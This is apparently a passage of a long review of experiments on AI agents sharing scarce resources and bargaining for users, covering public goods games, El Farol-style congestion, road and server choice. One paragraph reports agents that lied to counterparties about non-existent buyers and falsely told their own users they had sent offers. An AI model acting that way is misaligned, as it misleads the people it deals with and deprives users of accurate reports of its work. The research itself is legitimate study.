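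The difference came from what Zhu and colleagues call the "human filter", not from a better model. Players who had an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored its suggestions, even though the AI's offers created more surplus than people's offers in all three games. In the example above, a Delegate would have offered 7 chips for 3, but a cautious player might dislike giving away that many and change the offer to 3 for 3. The partner would lose 3 by accepting, so they would decline, and neither side would gain anything.

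Players who did not use the AI also benefited when others delegated, earning a 21.6% higher surplus. The Delegate's better offers gave them more good trades to accept, although it could have tried to exploit them instead. This is a positive externality, but the figure is less reliable than a comparison of groups would be because players chose when to delegate.

The rules of the game also favour this result. A proposal makes money only if someone accepts it, so even an agent that cares only about its own user has to offer the other side something. The agent can still harm the third player if the chips they wanted go to someone else, but the main way to gain is to find trades that suit both sides. Zhu and colleagues warn that other games may produce different results. An agent that books the last available driving test doesn't need the agreement of the learner who wanted it.

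In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents bargain over real goods for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then received an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted offers and haggled without consulting their users. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent, however, bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

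In two of the three other versions of the market that Anthropic ran, a random half of the agents used a smaller, weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Users with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where half of all items sold for $12 or less. Users hardly noticed the difference and rated deals made by either model as almost equally fair. Of the 28 users who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred the results from Haiku.

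Like higher hospital bills, these price differences only move money from one side to the other. The extra deals may have created value, although some probably left users with weaker agents worse off.

Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard, while one wanted his to be nice because the buyers were his colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Since agents did the bargaining in every version, the experiment cannot show whether the employees would have been kinder or tougher in person. They were also volunteers who had to meet afterwards to hand over the goods, which gave them more reason to be fair than strangers have.

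A user can also influence an agent while it bargains. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight language models and seven games. Another language model played the user, so the results show how agents behave and are only weak evidence about people. In some runs, the agent received a description of what its user wanted and then bargained alone. In others, it could consult the simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal.

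The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was largest when the two sides mainly argued over a price or how to split $100, where more for one usually means less for the other. The gain was not significant in two games with several kinds of goods, where both sides can benefit by giving up what they value least. The users therefore seem to have helped their agents more with claiming a larger share than with finding better trades.

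Agents with a user also misled the other side about twice as often, for example by threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist. In 14.3% of games they misbehaved towards their own user, for instance by claiming to have sent an offer when they had not. A user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" did not increase earnings, but the misconduct remained. Involving a person is therefore not enough to keep an agent honest, especially when the user cannot read what the agent tells the other side, as in these games.

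### Why the results differ

Whether people choose selfish or cooperative agents depends heavily on the game. In the collective-risk dilemma, participants who chose an agent from a list tended to choose generous ones. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, participants who chose an agent by looking at its past die reports preferred dishonest ones. Participants chose agents in similar ways in both games, but a generous agent helped its user avoid a shared loss, while an honest one only cost its user money.

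How people give instructions also affects their behavior, even within the same game. In the die task, honesty fell from about 75% to 15% when participants set a dial instead of writing rules. Participants who programmed agents for the collective-risk dilemma also had to write rules, entering what the agent would give in each case, so anyone who wanted to contribute nothing had to enter a zero. A user who tells an agent only to "get the best result" can avoid thinking about who loses as a result.

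Deciding in advance seems to help when it keeps people from focusing on an immediate reward or a grudge. It does not help much when people give in to temptation while planning, as did participants who set the dial to profit before the first report. It can do harm when a group has to hit an exact target and nobody can correct the agents along the way.

By these standards, an agent that books driving tests or hospital appointments is closer to the die task than to the trading game. Its user can simply ask for the earliest date, and the people who lose the slot are strangers who don't have to agree. A booking page would make the choice more explicit if it showed how many others were waiting and asked users whether they really needed the earliest date. In the experiments, people were more honest when they had to be explicit, but nobody has tested whether being explicit would also make them give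 up a place in a queue.

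## What do current language models do when told to put their own user first?

When a user tells an agent only to "get the best result", the language model running the agent chooses the strategy. Willis and colleagues, who described the assistants that slow down a shared online service, tested which strategies models produce and what happens when many agents follow them. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are small, cheap models from three leading developers. No real users took part. The researchers instructed the models to be selfish to represent a user who cares only about their own result, and to care about the group to represent a more considerate user.

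### From an instruction to a program

Each model received the rules of a game and a request to design a strategy with a selfish or collective attitude. The requests used four words for the selfish attitude (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested and selfish) and four for the collective one (altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial), so that the results would not depend on a single word. The model first described its strategy in plain language, then turned the description into a short program. In each round, the program received the number of other players who had cooperated earlier, but not their identities, and chose whether to cooperate.

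The researchers collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. The games were the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a collective-risk dilemma in which half the group must contribute, and the common-pool resource game. Each lasted 20 rounds. Because a model writes each strategy only once, the researchers could simulate groups of up to 256 agents. A developer could also read a strategy before letting an agent use it.

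GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical selfish strategy for the public goods game contributes nothing in the first or last round. In between, it contributes only after at least half of the other players have contributed for two rounds in a row. If fewer than half contribute for two rounds in a row, it never contributes again. If everyone in a group follows this strategy, nobody ever contributes, even though it looks like cautious cooperation, because the first two rounds trigger the permanent refusal. The model's typical collective strategy contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous round.

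Willis and colleagues measured how cooperative the strategies were by running each program in a four-player game of seven rounds, against every possible sequence of choices by the other three players. The table shows how often the programs cooperated under a collective instruction and under a selfish one.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
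| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |

All three models clearly responded to the instruction, but these rates differ from those in actual play. The number of possible histories quadruples with each round, so three quarters of the situations fall in the last round, when nearly all selfish strategies contribute nothing. In the earlier rounds of the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies contributed much more often than those of the other two models. Gemini's collective strategies look less generous partly because many keep their unit in the last round.

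The exact word in the prompt sometimes mattered too. In the common-pool game, the strategies models wrote for the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to the other collective strategies. This may be because the group's total harvest is highest if everyone takes extra in the last round, when there is no future harvest to protect. A strategy for maximizing the total can therefore look selfish at the end.

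### How many selfish agents a group can bear

Willis and colleagues then mixed selfish and collective strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured social welfare on a scale from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

In the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT agents collapsed when the share of agents told to act for the group fell to around 40%. Groups made up only of selfish GPT agents did almost as badly as possible. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every agent was selfish, mainly because its selfish agents were more likely to contribute in the first round, which gave the others a reason to keep contributing.

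In the collective-risk dilemma, groups did best when about half the agents had a collective instruction, and wasted contributions when more did. Groups of Claude agents still did well when 40% had that instruction, while GPT groups needed about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%.

Groups of four Gemini agents did well in the common-pool game, whatever the mix of instructions. Groups of 64 reached only about 50% of the scale, even when every agent had a collective instruction. A developer who tested only small groups would have missed this failure.

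### When users copy whoever does better

Users can change their instructions, and they may do so when they hear that someone else's agent gets better results. Willis and colleagues simulated this with 512 users, who each start with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. Each user's agent plays four games in randomly drawn groups.
2. Each user compares their agent's total payoff with that of one other user, chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude.
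3. Occasionally, a user switches to a random model or attitude.
4. Anyone who has changed receives a new strategy from those that the chosen model wrote with the chosen attitude.

Users are only slightly more likely to copy peers with higher payoffs. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and a user copies a peer with the same payoff half the time. The chance rises to 52.5% if the peer's payoff is 0.1 higher and falls to 47.5% if it is 0.1 lower. Over 2,000 repetitions, this small bias is enough to change the population. The table shows the average over the last 100 repetitions of 100 separate runs.

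| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Welfare in groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In groups of 64, a welfare of 4% in the public goods game means that each player gets about 1.04 units a round, compared with 1 if nobody contributes and 2 if everyone does. The 23% in the collective-risk dilemma is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed. That score is above zero because the worst outcome in this game is missing the target by a single contribution.

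Users copy the agent that earns the most for its owner, even if it leaves the group worse off. GPT's selfish strategies spread furthest in these two games, reaching 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk dilemma. Gemini's selfish strategies reached only 16% of users in the public goods game, where they harm the group much less than GPT's do.

### Why small groups protect cooperation

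Willis and colleagues think small groups help because some of them, by chance, contain only collective agents, which then earn so much that other users copy them. If one user in ten has a selfish agent, about 66% of groups of 4 contain no selfish agents, compared with only about 0.1% of groups of 64.

An agent in a small group also has more influence on the others. Suppose three agents contribute in the first round of the public goods game, and afterwards only if all three other players contributed in the previous round. Gemini's collective strategies come close to this rule. If the fourth agent always contributes, it gets 2 in every round, or 40 over 20 rounds. If it never contributes, it gets 2.5 in the first round but only 1 in each of the other 19, or 21.5 in total, so even a selfish agent does better by contributing.

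Suppose 63 agents in a group of 64 contribute as long as at least half the group does. If the remaining agent never contributes, the others still do, and it gets about 2.97 per round instead of 2. A higher threshold would punish it, but then a single selfish agent would end cooperation for all 64.

Influence seems to matter more than lucky draws. Welfare in groups of 4 barely changed when each agent played 16 games between comparisons instead of 4, which evens out the luck. In the public goods game, it was 63% with 16 games and 65% with 4.

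In the collective-risk dilemma, collective agents had less protection in small groups. Collective agents often contribute more than the group needs, so an agent that contributes less usually still gets the benefit.

In the common-pool game, welfare could be high even when few users were considerate. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the share with a collective attitude in groups of 4 fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. After this change, 87% of users had Gemini with a selfish instruction, which does little harm in groups that small. How a model interprets a selfish instruction can therefore matter more than whether its user gives one.

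### What the simulation leaves out

Willis and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort to limit costs. More capable models might write better strategies, but under a selfish instruction, a better strategy could be one that takes more. The agents can only cooperate or not, whereas an assistant using a real online service can send any number of requests. They also cannot communicate or recognise one another, so they cannot make agreements or build reputations. Their programs respond to what others do, but the model cannot revise a failing strategy.

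The simulated users switch models freely, have no brand loyalty and can see what others earn. Real users would probably switch more slowly, which would delay the spread of selfish strategies but might not stop it. Most importantly, the models were always told explicitly which attitude to take. Few people would ask for an "opportunistic" assistant, and the experiment does not show what the models do when a user just asks them to do a job.

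### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

Other experiments don't specify an attitude toward the other players, which is closer to what happens when a user says nothing about other people. Some of these suggest that models free-ride more when they reason step by step before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play one round of the four-player public goods game with a doubled pot. They compared models from four developers with versions designed to reason, and ran each one 100 times.

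| Models compared | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o's contributions also fell when Li and Shirado had it write out its reasoning, from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. In one trial, its final step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt gave it no goal.

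Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but the more o1 agents a group contained, the less it earned in total. The same pattern lets selfish strategies spread when users copy whoever earns the most.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round they could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens a round, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The o1-mini agents earned about 39.8 tokens a round, almost exactly what they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

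Some results in the same two studies don't fit this explanation. The reasoning model o3-mini contributed more when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let it reason for longer. It gave 9.3 tokens on the lowest setting and 11.1 and 12.6 on the higher ones, although the last figure comes from a single run. DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed in Li and Shirado's game, but in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' longer game it gave an average of 14.3 tokens and always gave more than 5.

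More recent models fit the explanation even less well. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng et al., 2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The three reasoning models cooperated 52 to 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5. They cooperated 91% of the time with a partner programmed to be generous, but only 18% with one programmed to exploit them.

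The older models' cooperation may also have been less deliberate than it looked. de Melo and colleagues had the models play a second game where cooperating is always best for both the player and the group. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. If a model doesn't cooperate even when it gains nothing by refusing, its cooperation elsewhere is weak evidence of concern for others.

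The newer models differed most in the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 never did, while Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. Someone who knew which model they were dealing with could exploit this, for example by betraying Claude in that round.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. In the games that test cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Two models were tested both with and without reasoning, which gives a fairly direct test of its effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 to 40% of the time either way, and Gemini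 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

Affonso's figures are less precise than they look. The largest models played each game only once against each programmed opponent, while most of the smaller ones also played against one another, so the two ends of the range are not strictly comparable. He also reports about 6,000 fewer trials than his two experimental designs add up to. But the gap between developers is still large among models he tested in the same way, such as GPT-5 Nano at 1.5% and Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8%.

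A model's cooperation can also depend on how researchers present the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 to 100% of Li and Shirado's trials of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but in only 8.3% of Affonso's. Its rate in Affonso's trials was below 19% even in the first round, before it had seen its opponents' choices, so uncooperative opponents can't explain the difference. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner or contributing to a group project, whereas Affonso labelled the options with letters and listed the payoffs. Words such as "give" and "contribute" probably prompted much of the cooperation. An agent that books appointments would see a list of free slots, with nothing to suggest that taking one deprives somebody else.

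### Agents that can donate, sabotage and advise

Some simulations give models more than two options. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, language models managed a common-pool resource. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models consistently used up the resource "despite good intentions", which points to poor planning more than greed. Willis and colleagues note that Pedro Curvo and colleagues replicated the study in 2025 and extended it to other languages.

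In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) built a small economy of five agents, each with a different small model. The agents spend energy on every word they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out stops until another agent donates energy to it. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own energy in one version and the group's total energy in the other.

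In the main experiment, agents with the selfish goal never donated energy. With the shared goal, they often did, mostly to revive the two largest models, which used the most energy. But they were not good at judging where the energy would help the group most. The donations kept these two models active for about five days longer in a 30-day simulation, but they still spent at least twice as much energy as they earned. Some of the donors also ran out of energy, which never happened to them under the selfish goal.

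Hansen and colleagues also let agents sabotage a job, using little energy, so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one agent did so, four times, and only under the selfish goal. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage took an agent's whole turn and left it no chance to earn energy that day. Even a purely selfish agent would usually have worked instead.

At the start of each day, every agent recommended an action to all the others, which did not use up a turn. Agents with the selfish goal more often recommended the same job to several others while choosing a different one for themselves. Since agents who solved the same job split the reward, this advice tended to reduce their rivals' earnings. Some also asked for donations, although the others' goal gave them no reason to agree. The experiment had only five runs per setting, and some of the bad advice may have been careless,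 but it was more common under the selfish goal, which suggests that the instruction contributed to it.

Without the messages, agents chose the same job more often. Clashes per run rose from 12.8 to 21.0 under the selfish goal and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the shared one. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the messages helped agents coordinate. But agents that sent no messages also saved energy and stayed active longer, so more of them competed for the same jobs, which probably explains part of the rise. In another experiment, where agents could exchange messages and none ran out of energy, there were still about 19 to 20 clashes per run.

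## Do cleverer or better-informed agents share scarce capacity better?

Better reasoning does not always prevent clashes like those in Hansen and colleagues' small economy, because agents that reason alike go to the same place.

### The El Farol problem

W. Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) imagines 100 people who decide every week whether to go to a bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. Each person decides without consulting the others and knows only how many people came in past weeks. This is called the El Farol problem, after a bar in Santa Fe.

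No forecast of a bar's attendance can be right if everyone relies on it to decide whether to go. Suppose 100 people go only when they expect a quiet night, and they all assume attendance will match last week's. If 35 people came last week, all 100 go this week because they expect it to be quiet. Nobody goes next week because they all expect a crowd, and all 100 go the week after. A more sophisticated forecast would fail in the same way if everyone shared it.

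Arthur gave his simulated bar-goers varied forecasting rules, such as last week's attendance or the average of the last four weeks. Each person followed whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. When most of the rules in use predicted a crowd, few people came, so rules that predicted a quiet night became more popular. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same rules.

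*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives a formula for how similar choices affect attendance. If N agents each go with probability p, the variance of attendance is N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. It is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. With 100 agents and p = 0.6, attendance typically differs from the expected 60 by about 5 if ρ is 0, by about 16 if ρ is 0.1, and by about 49 if ρ is 1.

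Correlated choices do not even out in a large group the way independent ones do. With 10,000 people choosing independently, the typical deviation is about 0.5% of the population. If the correlation ρ between their choices is 0.1, the deviation is still about 15%.

### Do more capable models cause fewer overloads?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. If too many tried to use it, it overloaded. Johnson ran the agents on small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because these fit on devices such as cars and medical monitors.

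Johnson compares five populations. The simplest consists of identical agents that do not learn. The others add learning, a variety of models or both. In the most elaborate one, agents also form groups with others that behave similarly. The populations with both variety and learning overload the resource least when it can serve more than about half the agents, but the simplest population does best when it can serve fewer. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, but that with five stations they should have varied models that learn.

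The simplest population has an unfair advantage, however. Johnson gives each of its agents the right probability of trying to use the resource, which is the capacity divided by the number of agents. Agents in the more elaborate populations know neither of these numbers. With seven agents and a capacity of 1, each agent in the simplest population tries one time in seven, and the resource overloads in about 26% of rounds. These agents just toss a weighted coin, so their success doesn't show how well simple language models share.

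Even in those populations, each model only predicts the next digit in a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,". Separate code uses the capacity, which the model isn't given, to convert the prediction into a probability that demand will fit. A number then determines whether the agent tends to follow the forecast or do the opposite, and learning changes this number but not the model.

Johnson's most striking result is that some agents do very well while the system fails. In the most elaborate population, agents that tend to follow their forecasts win 84.2% of rounds at a capacity of 1, even though the resource overloads in 91.5% of rounds. This is possible because an agent also wins if it holds back during an overload. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, these agents must have won at least 75.7% of all rounds by staying away. A hospital monitor could therefore have a high win rate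 while rarely sending its data.

The low overload rates at high capacity are also less impressive than they look, because Johnson's comparison of the populations counts overloads but not unused capacity. In the most elaborate population, only about three or four agents try to use the resource even when it could serve more. The simplest agents aim to fill it, so at a capacity of 6 they overload it in 34% of rounds. If each of them instead tried half the time, they would overload it in only 0.8% of rounds but leave about 40% of it unused.

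Johnson cites his study with Mori, in which three or four agents played a similar game, to show that larger models have the same problem. With four agents and a capacity of 2, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Agents that tossed a fair coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

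Mori and Johnson warn that model size may not explain the difference, because the runs also varied in other ways, including the agents' assigned personalities. Among three large-model agents with a capacity of 1, overloads ranged from 25% of rounds when the agents were cautious to 89% when they were optimistic. The figures for individual agents also fit poorly with the 72.5% overload rate. An overload must involve at least three of the four agents, so the average agent would have been involved in one in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models in a category whose average is 20.6%.

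The scoring encourages overloads. With four agents and a capacity of 2, an agent wins by going if at most one of the other three goes, and wins by staying away only if all three go. If the others toss fair coins, going wins half the time and staying away wins one time in eight, so a self-interested agent would go more often. If all four go with the same probability, the Nash equilibrium is about 65%, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The small models came close to this figure. Their overloads may therefore reflect the game's incentives more than poor reasoning, although the large models did worse than self-interest alone would predict.

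### A warning about a crowded road

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) found that 20 language-model agents did not fully solve the problem and behaved much like humans. A later experiment tested both agents and people, and the two groups behaved very differently.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose between two identical roads every simulated morning. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so it takes 60 minutes if they split evenly. An even split is both the best outcome for the group and a Nash equilibrium, so self-interest does no harm here, unlike in Braess's paradox. The agents used GPT-5.4 Mini without step-by-step reasoning and could see their own recent travel times. Some groups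 also received a daily message.

| Daily message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Agents that chose a road by tossing a coin would have averaged 60.8 minutes, less than the agents averaged with any of the messages. Without a message, almost every agent changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the same crowded road. Most of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion.

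When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95.2 minutes but would have needed only 26.4 if it alone had switched. An agent that served only its own user well would have switched, which would also have shortened the average trip. Yet all ten groups continued to day 100, and none escaped the pattern.

Reasoning sometimes helped. When GPT-5.4 Mini reasoned before choosing, the average trip with the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged about 92 minutes at its default reasoning setting, even with only the tip. Reasoning makes some models free-ride, but that can't explain Luna's result, because the agents gained nothing by staying on the crowded road. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ezaki and colleagues had told all the agents to consider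 how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip.

The researchers also had 240 people play in groups of 20. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw yesterday's travel times or the tip with the warning. Groups of that size would get the same average by tossing coins. Some people usually followed the message and others usually did the opposite, which may be why they stayed spread out.

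Another 240 people played in groups that included agents and received the tip with the warning. As the agents kept avoiding the recommended road, people increasingly took it. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80. If these had been real trips, the agents' users would have travelled longer because their agents chose alike, while other drivers used an almost empty road.

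The warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when every agent saw yesterday's travel times, but 65 minutes when five agents received the tip and warning instead. About 70% of agents that saw the travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with 4% of those that received the warning, so mixing the two brought the groups closer to an even split between the roads.

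### Good news about a server

Accurate information can also lead all agents to choose the same resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and told it to complete that job before a deadline. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. If a server received too many jobs, it rejected some at random, and the agents that had sent them could try again if any rounds remained.

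Server A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. Agents did much better when they knew that a recovery was possible. In one comparison, GPT-6 Luna's agents missed 61% of deadlines without this information and 7% with it, because the agents that knew tried server A again.

To test how agents respond when they learn that a server has recovered, the researchers controlled the first three rounds so that nine jobs remained for the last round, then showed all nine agents a record that server A had just completed a job. The two servers could together complete eight of the nine jobs, but the Claude Haiku 5.5 agents all chose server A, which completed six while server B sat idle.

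| Agents at A | Agents at B | Jobs completed | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 67% | – |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 75% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 67% |

The loss is a coordination failure, not a result of greed. If eight agents choose server A, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of success there and is certain to succeed at server B. A self-interested agent that expected this would therefore choose B. The first two agents to do so would each raise the number of completed jobs by one. With seven agents at A and two at B, no agent gains by switching, and the servers complete as many jobs as they can.

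The agents had to choose without seeing the others' choices. If they all chose independently with the same probability, the group would do best when each picked server A about 74% of the time, completing 7.40 jobs on average. Self-interested agents would pick A slightly too often, 81% of the time, and complete 7.29. Compared with the best independent choice, the group would complete about 0.1 fewer jobs because of self-interest, but it actually completed 1.4 fewer because the agents chose alike.

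Telling the agents that only nine of them remained made little difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 still always chose server A, and GPT-6 Luna chose it about as often as before on average. More capable models did no better. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both with reasoning, completed six jobs on average, the same as the smaller Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents instead sent most of their jobs to the smaller server and completed only 4.88 on average.

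The news about server A increased the number of completed jobs in some cases and reduced it in others. It raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 2.12 to 6.00, because without it most agents did not use the recovered server. But when Ezaki and colleagues reduced server A's capacity to three, the news lowered GPT-6 Luna's average from 4.71 to 3.75. Without the news, the agents had split between the two servers, at least partly because some did not know that A was working.

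Crowding does no harm when there is enough room or time. If only six jobs remain, server A can complete them all. If nine jobs and two rounds remain, it can complete six in the first round and three in the second. The researchers confirmed with Haiku and Luna that sending every job to server A caused no loss in either case.

### Identical and different numbers

Giving similar agents different inputs can make them choose differently. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the final round with a random number between 0 and 1 in each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number, and in others, each received a different one. Both kinds of group used the same set of numbers equally often, so they differed only in how the numbers were distributed among the agents. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

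| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's agents chose server A about 73% of the time whether their numbers were the same or different. The results depended on whether agents in the same group made different choices. In an earlier test, Sol never chose server B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. If nine agents all receive 0.8, most of them may crowd into server B, the smaller server. If they receive different numbers, usually only a few get one above 0.7, so server B gets about as many jobs as it can handle.

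The numbers helped Haiku only when the agents had a rule for using them. When the researchers told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use server B and the rest to use server A, both Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. A rule that covered only some of the agents could make results worse. When the researchers sent agents with low numbers to B but let the others choose freely, GPT-6 Luna's average fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the others also chose B.

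Identical inputs can cause problems even when agents share a goal. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to bring the share of the group taking part in an activity as close as possible to one third. The prompt included a long identification number. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually took part if this number was in the lowest third of the possible range, although nobody had told them to use it.

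This works well if every agent has its own random number. When all four agents had the same number, they made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, compared with about 20% if they had chosen independently. On average, the groups ended up further from the target than if no agent had taken part. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the share of unanimous groups only to 61% for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini.

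### When information, variety and randomness help

Information about spare capacity helps most when agents would otherwise overlook that capacity and there is room for everyone who responds. When there isn't enough room, the information has to reach only some agents or come with a way to divide them. Its format also matters, but the effect differs between models. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, agents moved around a circle after reading where the others were. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, while Claude agents did the reverse when the influence between agents was strong.

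Variety helps only if agents respond differently to the same input, but models from different developers do not always do so. When GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models saw the same identification numbers, they made the same choice in 91 to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected by chance. Mixing these models might do little to spread demand, although nobody has tested mixed groups in this task. People's habits differed more in the road experiment, but a developer would have to build such differences into agents.

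Random choice works well when agents know the right probability and draw their random numbers independently. It is most reliable in large groups, where chance differences largely even out. In a small group it still wastes some capacity. Nine agents choosing independently can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, while assigning seven to server A and two to server B completes eight every time.

Randomness also leaves a small conflict of interest. Suppose eight agents follow the rule that sends numbers below 0.22 to server B, and the ninth draws 0.1. It has a 77% chance of success if it uses server B, as the rule requires, but 83% if it uses server A. If every agent reasoned this way, they would all be back at server A, each with a 67% chance. A fixed assignment of seven agents to A and two to B avoids this problem because no agent could do better by moving.

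## Can agents be trained to count other people's results?

Developers can train an agent to consider other people by including those people's results in its reward. In training, the self-driving cars in Ingolstadt lost reward for part of the delay they caused, but measuring that delay required a separate simulation for each car. Other methods need only the results that the agents achieve.

### Scoring a group by its weakest member

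Schossau and colleagues had groups of four simulated agents gather food and gave all four the same score. The score was the smallest, the average or the largest of the amounts the four agents held at the end. The agents could also give food to one another, so the three scores reward very different behaviour, as this example shows.

| What the agents do | Food held | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
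| Each keeps what it gathers | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| The first gives 2 to the last | 8, 8, 6, 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
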